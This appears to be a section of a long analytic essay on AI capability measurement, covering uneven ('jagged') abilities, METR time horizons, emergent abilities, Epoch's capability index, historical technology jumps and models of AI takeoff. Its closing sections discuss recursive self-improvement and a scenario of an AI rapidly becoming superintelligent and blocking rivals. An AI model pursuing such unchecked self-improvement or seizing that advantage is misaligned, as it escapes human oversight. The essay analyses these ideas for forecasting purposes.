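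A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, judged from questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. It got 62% of the relevant questions right. If a tester repeated the hardest of them 500 times, the model's average score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

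Zhou and colleagues drew up such profiles for 15 models, the strongest being OpenAI's o1. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason step by step before answering did better at logic, mathematics, picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, although only about 300 questions in the battery tested the last of these. Small models that had learned to imitate a larger reasoning model could therefore reason fairly well while knowing much less than the large models. Different kinds of development effort improved different parts of the profile, which fits what section 4 called the contingent world.

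The profiles also make failures easier to predict. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate from the ratings whether a model would answer a question correctly. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program identified which was which about 84% of the time, and 75% of the time on benchmarks it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. So a good part of the unevenness follows a pattern, even if users have trouble seeing it. But only language models answered the questions, so the profiles compare models with each other and not with people.

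Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, looked for unevenness within a single kind of task. They asked 30 versions of 19 models for as many different ideas as possible on each of 155 scientific questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force. Models that produced many ideas on general questions also tended to produce many on scientific ones, with a correlation of 0.76, but the models ranked differently on the two kinds of question. The stronger models also varied more from question to question, producing many ideas on some and very few on others.

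Mathur and colleagues take this variation as a sign of jaggedness. Part of it probably just reflects the models' averages, since a model that averages three ideas per question has much less room to vary than one that averages thirty. Without human answers to the same questions, we also can't tell whether the models ran out of ideas on questions where scientists wouldn't.

### Time horizons in different domains

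METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, estimates models' time horizons, which section 4 introduced. Its researchers find out how long various tasks take a skilled person, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve:

P(success) = σ(β × log₂(*h*/*t*))

- *t* is the time the task takes a person.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.
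- σ is the S-shaped logistic function from section 4.

The formula gives 50% when *t* equals *h*. The horizon measures how long tasks take a human, not the model, which may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

METR's original study of software and research tasks found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months from 2024. METR (2026) repeated the measurement with new tasks in January 2026 and again got a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for the whole period, although it reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

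METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether other kinds of work followed the same trend by applying the method to nine existing benchmarks and to data on Tesla's self-driving software. The results cover the leading models of the first half of 2025.

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Where the human times came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | Timed people for most of METR's own tasks, estimates for some other tests |
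| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar | Recordings of people doing the tasks |
| Self-driving | Not comparable (based on failures while driving) | About 20 months | Not needed |
| Questions about videos | Not meaningful | None given | None (only the length of the video) |

AI systems are worse at operating a computer than at writing software, by a much wider margin than most people would guess, since a person who can write a program in an hour can also click through a menu. The OSWorld team, which created one of the computer-use tests, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reports that people completed about 73% of the OSWorld tasks, in a median time of 112 seconds, while the best AI systems completed a little over 40%. Those figures are from 2025, and METR found that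 the horizon for computer use was growing about as fast as the horizons for other kinds of work, but was roughly two years behind them.

The method is unreliable for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of half an hour to an hour. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, mostly because a longer video doesn't make a question much harder. Human time works as a common unit for comparing domains only where longer tasks are also harder for the model.

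Even in software, a horizon is less exact than it looks. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that METR's original test suite had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. A few lucky or unlucky results on those tasks could shift the estimated horizon noticeably.

The horizon also depends on how often the model has to succeed. METR's average slope on its own tasks was about 0.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the task has to be shorter by ln(4)/0.6 = 2.3 doublings, or a factor of about five. A model with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes therefore has an 80% horizon of about 20 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 30 seconds. The 99% figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If a task is a long chain of steps with the same risk of failure at each step, as the philosopher Toby Ord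 has suggested, the chance of success falls exponentially with length. The 80% horizon is then 32 minutes and the 99% horizon is almost a minute and a half.

Demanding more reliability can change which domain looks stronger. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes with a slope of 0.6 in one domain, and 60 minutes with a slope of 1.2 in another. At 80% reliability, the first horizon shrinks to 20 minutes and the second to 27. METR found a much steeper slope for competitive programming than for its own software tasks.

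### Where the unevenness comes from

Models are good at what developers train them on, and the choice of training data is partly haphazard. According to unofficial notes by cussid-huaz, in *Jagged Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 mainly because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess to the data, although the improvement looked like a benefit of scale. This account is second-hand, and one game is weak evidence. If the account is right, some of a model's strengths exist because an engineer was interested in those subjects.

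Helen Toner, who works on AI policy at Georgetown University, gives more weight to how developers train models after that. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and gets a reward for good ones. Toner explains in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that this works extremely well when a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. It works less well for business strategy, where the results may take years to appear, or for arranging a family's summer camps, where nobody can easily write down what counts as a good plan. Morris and colleagues also suspect that training on checkable rewards makes models more jagged, but they present this as something for developers to measure.

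If that is the cause, benchmarks probably understate the unevenness. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. Work that is hard to score is less likely to appear in a benchmark and less likely to improve through this kind of training.

Another cause is that models learn little on the job. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories. Toner describes a colleague who manages their centre's finances through several awkward university systems, some with out-of-date instructions. No step needs great intellect, but the colleague knows which document to ignore and whom to phone, and none of that is in a file that a model could read. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* similarly compares a model with a new hire or a remote contractor who lacks context, so an eight-hour horizon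 does not mean that a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

Toner mentions two further obstacles that have less to do with training. A model that helps a research team works among people who want it to succeed, but one that deals with the public or an enemy army will meet people trying to trick it. Much work is also physical. Her husband is a chemist who builds and adjusts his own equipment, and she doubts that an AI without decades in a laboratory could match the advice of someone with that experience, even over a video call.

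Finally, some of the unevenness comes from using people as the yardstick. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) defines jaggedness relative to humans, and Morris and colleagues call the concept inherently anthropocentric. Measured against a typical language model, people would look jagged, because they can easily move a mouse but cannot read a thousand pages in a minute. Test designers can add to the effect. METR warns that some visual puzzles exist because their creators looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A profile that combines such puzzles with mathematics exams will show a large gap between the two. The gap is real, but because the puzzles were chosen to find it, its size is a poor guide to how uneven the model is on ordinary work.

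### Will it last?

Morris and colleagues write that the frontier of AI capability "is, and will likely remain, jagged". Toner suggests more tentatively that AI may keep getting better while remaining bad at important things. She disagrees with people who treat the weak spots as temporary. Some expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can replace any employee who works from home. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then repair its own deficits. Her clearest example is a chart by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-schooler and continues the line to an automated AI researcher. She grants that they might be right. Morris and colleagues also allow that a sufficiently advanced system might direct its own learning and remove its relative weaknesses.

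Specific weaknesses can disappear quickly. Gemini went from 41% to 75% on the visual puzzles in one generation. But strengths improve at the same time, so a model can lose an old weakness without its abilities becoming any more even.

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a reason why general progress might leave a model's abilities just as uneven. He compares a model's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with errors more likely in the middle of a long span. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance across is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users therefore meet a model's weaknesses more often than its average suggests. If developers double the number of pylons everywhere, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres. Errors become less likely, but 80%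 of the distance is still on the longer spans.

This result depends on spreading the new pylons evenly. Doubling the number of pylons adds two for every 10 metres of bridge, and an even spread brings the walker's average down to 3.4 metres. If developers instead put both in the 8-metre span, they divide it into three spans of about 2.7 metres. The walker's average drops to 2.5 metres, and the spans are nearly equal. So those who expect jaggedness to fade have a good argument wherever developers can find a weakness and train on it. Most of Toner's examples are cases where that is difficult, because nobody can score the work or write down the context. Her argument is stronger for those cases than for another of her examples, counting how many times the lines in a picture cross.

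METR's growth rates suggest that some gaps between AI abilities would widen while others would stay the same. If the horizon for software doubles every four months and the one for self-driving every twenty, then over twenty months the first grows 32-fold, the second doubles, and the ratio between them becomes 16 times as large. Computer use was growing about as fast as software, so the ratio between those two would stay at about 50. At that growth rate, a ratio of 50 meant a constant delay of about two years, which is not long for anyone planning a career.

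Toner says that lasting jaggedness is compatible with AI eventually beating people at most or all things, and with much disruption before then. Her claim is mainly about the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. On that reading, a model could remain very uneven after people had lost every advantage, for example if its weakest ability was one standard deviation above the human average and its strongest was thirty above. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's prediction that people will probably keep some strengths requires more than unevenness, because some of the model's abilities have to stay below the human level. The jaggedness index measures only the spread of abilities, so testing that prediction requires comparing a model's lowest scores with people's, on tests that cover enough kinds of work.

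## Whether abilities arrive suddenly

An AI system can go from failing a task to doing it well from one release to the next without becoming much more capable overall. For the threshold model to hold, many abilities would have to jump, or pass the human level, at about the same time, but most reports of sudden jumps concern single tests.

### Emergent abilities

By 2022, developers could predict fairly well how training with more computing power would reduce a language model's average error in guessing the next word. They could not predict individual skills in the same way. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Scores on tests of such an ability stay near the level of guessing until models reach a certain size, then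 rise well above it.

One of their examples is a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. Another test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that its design might explain why. Google's PaLM later did better than guessing with 540 billion parameters and without the main design changes they had proposed, so GPT-3's failure did not mean that a larger model would also fail.

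These charts plot performance against model size rather than time. Developers trained only a few sizes of each model, and the two largest PaLM models differed about tenfold in the computing power used to train them, so a gradual climb between them would look like a jump. Wei and colleagues also say that better training data may produce the same ability in a smaller model.

### The metric argument

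A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that researchers had created most of these jumps by the way they scored the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word or a few digits. Many tests give a point only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of *L* tokens right with probability *p^L*. For an answer of 20 tokens:

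| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all 20 right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.08% | 6 |
| 0.80 | 1.2% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

As a model improves, the number of wrong tokens falls in proportion to its error rate, but its chance of a perfect answer barely changes at first and then rises sharply. At a per-token accuracy of 0.70, the model gets about one answer in 1,250 entirely right, so it will probably score zero on a 100-question test.

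To connect this to size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that a model's error at predicting the next token falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows. This gives

*p*(*N*) = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^*α*)

where *c* is a positive constant and *α* a negative one, so *p* approaches 1 as *N* increases. Nothing in the formula jumps, but *p^L* plotted against *N* looks much like the published charts of emergent abilities, especially for long answers. They acknowledge that tokens are not really independent.

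"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored. It had four versions of GPT-3 multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. For answers of four or five digits, the share of perfect answers jumped as the models got larger. Counting the wrong tokens in the same outputs showed steady improvement instead. With many more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

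Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives a point if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. When they rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, its jumps disappeared. They could also create jumps on image tasks by choosing a suitable metric, though they knew of no earlier reports of jumps on such tasks.

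The 92% figure is hard to interpret because, when many tests use a scoring rule, many of the jumps will appear under that rule whatever causes them. The rescoring is better evidence because it changes the metric while keeping the model's answers the same.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the argument. They warned that exact matching "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the probability models assigned to the right answer rose well before their scores did. They thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that objection with the Brier score.

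### Steps that a gentler metric does not remove

Often an answer is useful only if it is entirely correct. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number can go to the wrong person, and a program with one wrong symbol may not run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. For someone who needs all 20 tokens to be right, a rise from 12% to 82% in fully correct answers is a real change, however smoothly the accuracy per token rose.

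The metric argument does make the change less surprising. Someone who knew that accuracy per token had risen from 0.90 to 0.95, and expected it to keep rising, could have forecast the jump. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) extends this kind of forecast to models that always choose their top-ranked token, or choose from the top few. It describes emergence as "a predictable macroscopic effect of a smooth power law at the token level". But a forecaster has to track per-token accuracy on the task in question, which is impossible for a task that nobody has thought of.

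Other studies found abrupt changes that remain under a smoother metric. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two sets of exam questions. It scored them by accuracy, by the probability they gave to the right answer, and by the Brier score. All three measures began to improve only once the model's error at predicting text fell below a certain level. This is good evidence that improvement begins at a tipping point, although it may be gradual from there.

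*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested copies of a model that differed only in their random starting point on adding numbers longer than those in the training data. The copies' scores fell into separate groups, even on a continuous measure based on each copy's error on its worst token. This suggests how an ability could be gradual on average but sudden in practice. Suppose 10% of small models learn a skill, 50% of medium ones and 90% of large ones. The average rises smoothly with size, but a company that can afford to train only one large model will see only whether that model learned the skill.

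*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also found sharp rises in the probability of the correct token, during training and across model sizes. The researchers linked these rises to a few attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from one token to another. By altering a small set of these heads, they could bring out an ability earlier than training would have. This is stronger evidence than a steep curve alone because it points to a change inside the model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures shifted abruptly together. But the models were small, and the measures included word length and vocabulary, which show little about useful skills.

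*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The two sides may be right about different abilities. The metric argument explains many of the jumps reported in 2022, but it does not show that every ability grows gradually.

### How sharp steps add up

Even if models learned every skill abruptly, their overall progress could still be smooth. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* cites one such hypothesis, the quantization model, which treats the smooth fall in a model's overall error as the sum of many skills, each learned abruptly. Suppose AI acquires 1,000 skills over ten years, each in a single day. If they are spread evenly, AI gains about 100 a year and the total rises steadily. If 900 of them arrive in the same month, the total jumps, even though each skill still takes one day to acquire.

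The same reasoning applies to passing the human level. Suppose that an index of AI capability rises 15 points a year, and that AI matches people on three tasks when the index reaches 130, 150 and 175. AI would then take (175 − 130)/15 = 3 years to go from matching people on the first task to matching them on all three. If the levels were instead 148, 150 and 152, this would take just over three months, and people would probably remember it as a single event.

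In general, the time the passage takes is the distance between the lowest and highest crossing points divided by the speed of the index. At 30 points a year, the 45-point spread takes 18 months. The index would have to rise by 540 points a year to cover it in one month. So people can agree about the index and about how steep each step is, but disagree about whether AI will pass people suddenly because they disagree about the spread of the crossing points.

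Nobody knows how widely the crossing points are spread for the tasks that matter most to the world. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, AI would pass people on about 95% of tasks within a 60-point range, which would take four years at 15 points a year. With a standard deviation of 3 points, it would take about ten months. Benchmarks are a poor sample for estimating the spread because they over-represent tasks that are easy to score.

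Whether progress looks sudden also depends on what people count. If a job requires all three tasks in the first example, AI can't do the job until the third crossing. Someone who counted only finished jobs would see no progress for three years and then a jump. Exact-match scoring has the same effect, but with tokens instead of tasks.

### The frontier of Epoch's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which section 4 described, is the best available record for testing whether capability as a whole has jumped. These are some of the models that set a new highest score, according to Epoch AI:

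| Release | Model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |

The frontier hardly moved in the year after GPT-4 and then sped up. In one analysis, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and estimates that growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The scores in that analysis go back to December 2021, and those from before 2023 are very uncertain. A newer analysis starts with GPT-4 and fits separate lines to two groups of models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 points a year since they first appeared in September 2024, while the others gained 6 points a year.

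Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well eight kinds of curve predicted data they had not been fitted to, using four measures that included the index and METR's time horizon. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the evidence for a true break is not conclusive.

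The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from a test in which models have five attempts to write working code and can't use other tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused on work under such limits, and there was also only about a year of earlier data. The three measures that showed acceleration depend mostly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so the acceleration may be less general than the word "capabilities" implies.

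The gap between the two lines is an estimate of the size of the 2024 jump. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for the others was at 132.6, a difference of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the older rate.

Since then the index has risen steadily, at just under 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to models released up to June 2026, gave 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8. On that day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model so far by this measure. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on the model gives it a score of 167, which the trend line would have reached only a month or two later.

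The steadiness is limited evidence. *General capability*, which objected that the index's intervals depend on modelling assumptions, also points out that benchmarks are "substantially endogenous to the models". People design new tests in response to what models can already do, which may affect the shape of the line. The pace could also be changing. The website Globaia reports a November 2026 estimate by METR that progress at one company, Anthropic, has about doubled. METR warned that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

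### ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4

While the index rose steadily, scores on some individual tests shot up. One such test, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, says people can solve all of them. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, its paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, reported a best AI score of 0.37%. An April revision raised this to 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. The other scores here come from the foundation's later pages on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

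| Model | Epoch's index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 167 | 62.7% |

Between the first two models, the index rose 6.6 points, which is five or six months of ordinary progress. The puzzle score went from almost nothing to 30%.

Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The 62.7% came from the foundation's standard harness, while the 99.9% came from one that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models. Comparing 99.9% with Opus 5's 30.2% from six weeks earlier counts a change of software as progress in the model. Still, people who can use that software do benefit from the extra 37 points.

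FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the tier was new, in July 2025. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The first score is from the original 50 problems and the second is from the 43 in Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026, which followed an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the whole set would have been about 9% on the sound ones.

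Steady progress on the index is compatible with rises like these. On the S-shaped curve behind the index, a benchmark score goes from 5% to 95% as ability rises by 5.9/*α*, where *α* is the benchmark's slope. If the slope were 0.4 per index point (an invented figure), that would be about 15 points, or one year of progress at the recent pace. Many such rises can average out to steady progress on the index as long as they happen at different times.

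It is also hard to call either rise a discontinuity, because neither test had a clear earlier trend. A score near zero gives little idea of how close a model is to success, as the 20-token example showed. New tests tend to start near zero by design, since a test that models already pass would be of little use. Still, nobody could have predicted from the index in March 2026 that scores on ARC-AGI-3 were about to rise so quickly. A forecaster who gets the overall pace right can still be badly wrong about a particular ability, and a dangerous ability could arrive just as unexpectedly.

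### Discontinuities in the history of technology

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for historical cases of technologies leaping ahead of their trends in order to judge how likely such a jump is in AI. The researchers began with about ninety suggested examples of possible jumps, many of them from the public, and eventually studied 38 trends in 21 areas. Because they chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, their figures are at best a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in technology in general.

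AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, or a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. It called a jump robust if, in its judgement, the jump clearly broke with the past trend.

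Sixty-three events produced jumps of more than ten years, but only ten produced jumps that were both large and robust. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one of these, and on average they accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. Five of the ten events were:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size | About 400 years |
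| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 years |

Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the measure and the trend used for comparison. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the first transatlantic telegraph was so slow that a ship would have been faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were not clearly more cost-effective than earlier explosives. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a steeper, hyperbolic trend that fits the earlier ships better.

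Jumps were also much more common in narrow measures. Trends in the features of particular products, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This resembles the contrast between single AI tests and an index of benchmarks, although such an index is a different kind of measure from, for example, the number of books printed in a century.

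The 1919 flight across the Atlantic shows how gradual progress can produce a real jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for the crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By the time one could, it was around four times as fast as the fastest liner. Similarly, an AI system could work much faster than a person but make too many mistakes to be useful. If its accuracy gradually improved until it was useful, it would already be much faster than a person.

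Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a 2008 point four years ahead of the trend stood out to Grace. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. She admits that two trends are not many.

She also noticed that jumps tend to accompany changes in the rate of growth. Fifteen of the trends changed pace relatively sharply at some point, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. She warns that this quick observation needs checking. Epoch's index may show the same pattern on a much smaller scale in 2024, with a jump of nine months followed by a steeper slope.

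A ten-year cut-off is very high for a field that moves as fast as AI. At 6 points a year, the index would have had to jump 60 points to qualify, more than its whole rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. A single release that added 28 points, or two years of progress at the current rate, would surprise almost everyone but still fall short of the cut-off.

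## How takeoff models use a human-level threshold

A takeoff can be fast without a sudden jump in any ability if AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, so that each advance makes the next one come sooner. The best-known models of takeoff estimate when this would happen and how fast progress would then be. Most mention the human level, but their arguments seldom depend on it.

### Bostrom's equation

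Bostrom's model is a single equation:

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

- *I* is the system's intelligence, and d*I*/d*t* is the rate at which it rises.
- *O* is optimization power, the effort that people or the system itself put into improving it.
- *R* is recalcitrance, or how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort.

According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected optimization power, the effort put into improving an AI, to rise in two stages. It would rise first when AI reached the human level and attracted more interest and investment. It would rise again after the crossover, when the system would supply most of the effort itself and contribute more as it improved. He thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, might fall at the same time, because a project could buy more hardware and a machine could quickly read what people had already written. He concluded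 that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes out the feedback. He sets optimization power equal to α*I* + β, where β is the effort of outsiders and α*I* is the system's own contribution, and holds recalcitrance constant at *k*:

d*I*/d*t* = (α*I* + β)/*k*

Intelligence then grows exponentially in the long run. The crossover comes where the two contributions are equal, at *I* = β/α. For example, if α is 0.1 a year, β is 10 points a year and *k* is 1, the crossover is at 100 points. A system that starts at zero takes 6.9 years to gain its first 100 points, 4.1 years to gain the next 100 and 2.9 years to gain the 100 after that. Progress speeds up the whole time, with no jump at the crossover, where the system gains about 20 points a year both just before and just after. The human level isn't in the equation,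 so it could be at 30 points or 300 without changing the curve.

Bostrom introduced the human level through his claim about investment, but investors did not wait for machines to reach it. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* similarly doubted that a machine would reach the human level without having already read most of the internet. Language models support this objection. They learned from enormous amounts of online text while they were still far worse than people at many things, so developers used up much of this supposed source of sudden improvement early on.

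The same summary illustrates the crossover with Google. If employees spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, making searches 10% faster saves 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement arrives only about 0.05% faster. The feedback becomes strong only when a product helps with nearly everything its makers do. The crossover therefore depends on how much of the work of building AI a system can do, and a system could reach it without being able to nurse a patient or negotiate a treaty.

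Benthall also objects that Bostrom gives no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. This matters because Bostrom's argument depends on how recalcitrance changes, which in turn depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. As section 1 showed, exponential growth becomes steady growth on a logarithmic scale. Changing the scale doesn't change the effort applied, so recalcitrance that is constant on the original scale rises in proportion to *I* on the logarithmic one.

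Benthall shows that if recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, the rate of growth settles to a constant and there is no explosion. He says Bostrom doesn't mention this possibility, which seems a little unfair because Bostrom expected diminishing returns from better diets, drugs and organizations, and eventually from simulated brains. They disagree mainly about how soon diminishing returns would set in for software.

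Benthall suggests a way to do without general intelligence. Only the abilities that help a system improve itself matter for an explosion, so one can ask how recalcitrant each of them is. He takes prediction as his example and lists four ways to get better at it:

- Calculating more accurately helps only until the calculations are perfect.
- Calculating faster helps only up to the limit of the hardware.
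- Better starting assumptions would help, but he thinks a system has no intelligent way to choose them without data.
- Better data would help too, but the system has to get it from the outside world.

He concludes that self-modification alone is very unlikely to produce an explosion. This is too strong, because a ceiling matters only to a system that is near it. According to Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), the quality of AI software was still doubling roughly once a year in 2023. But the shift from "intelligence" to "ability to do AI research" is an improvement, because the latter is easier to measure and Bostrom's equation works just as well with it.

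### One general insight or many small ones

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about fast takeoff in 2008, in blog posts now called the Foom Debate. "Foom" refers to the sudden rise in intelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* describes a typical scenario, in which a small team builds a system that improves itself from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system needs so little computing power that it could be a "brain in a box in a basement".

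Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could make a mind better at almost everything, including improving itself. His main precedent was the human brain, which differs from a chimpanzee's much less than human achievements would suggest. Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from many separate tools and pieces of knowledge, which people across the economy improve and share.

Hanson illustrated the point with an imaginary company, UberTool, that asks a venture capitalist to pay for a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the main improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. An investor would want to know why this company could improve its tools faster than everyone else combined, and Hanson put the same question to anyone who expected a single AI project to do so. According to *Superintelligence 6*, he also asked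 why earlier tools that help people make better tools had not led to explosive improvement. His example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who had proposed using computers to create a rapidly self-improving set of tools.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on this disagreement. If a mind consists of 100 equally important modules and each discovery doubles the performance of a different one, a discovery raises total performance by about 1% at first, and doubling the total takes 100 discoveries. Rivals will probably make some of them first. If a single insight doubles the performance of all 100 modules, one team can double the total in a day and pull far ahead of everyone else.

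Neither Yudkowsky's position nor Hanson's depends on whether minds can be ranked on a single scale. Yudkowsky's does require that many abilities improve together and that one project can get far ahead of the rest of the world. The evidence since 2008 supports him more on the first point. General training methods have improved language models at law, programming and chemistry at once, which is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence consists of a hundred modules that each need separate work. On the second point, the evidence favors Hanson. The leading models have needed huge amounts of computing power, several companies have built models of similar ability, and Epoch's index has risen steadily since late 2024. Someone who still expects foom can say that it will come from a different kind of AI, but then the success of language models is not much evidence for it.

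Yudkowsky's scenario does have a sharp threshold, at the point where an AI's improvement of itself becomes self-reinforcing. He once placed that point below the human level. Others on his side of the argument have since criticized Bostrom's use of the human level as a poor marker. They prefer to ask whether an AI can match an average engineer in at least one messy, real-world scientific field, or whether it can stop rivals from deploying their own systems. An AI could do either without ranking above people in general.

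### Christiano's test of world output

In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI takeoff would probably be slow. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

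This would be slow only by comparison, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and an economy that grows by 3% a year takes about 23 years to double. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with Bostrom's, under which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. A takeoff that lasted a few years could be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, so people who disagree about whether takeoff will be "slow" may be expecting the same thing.

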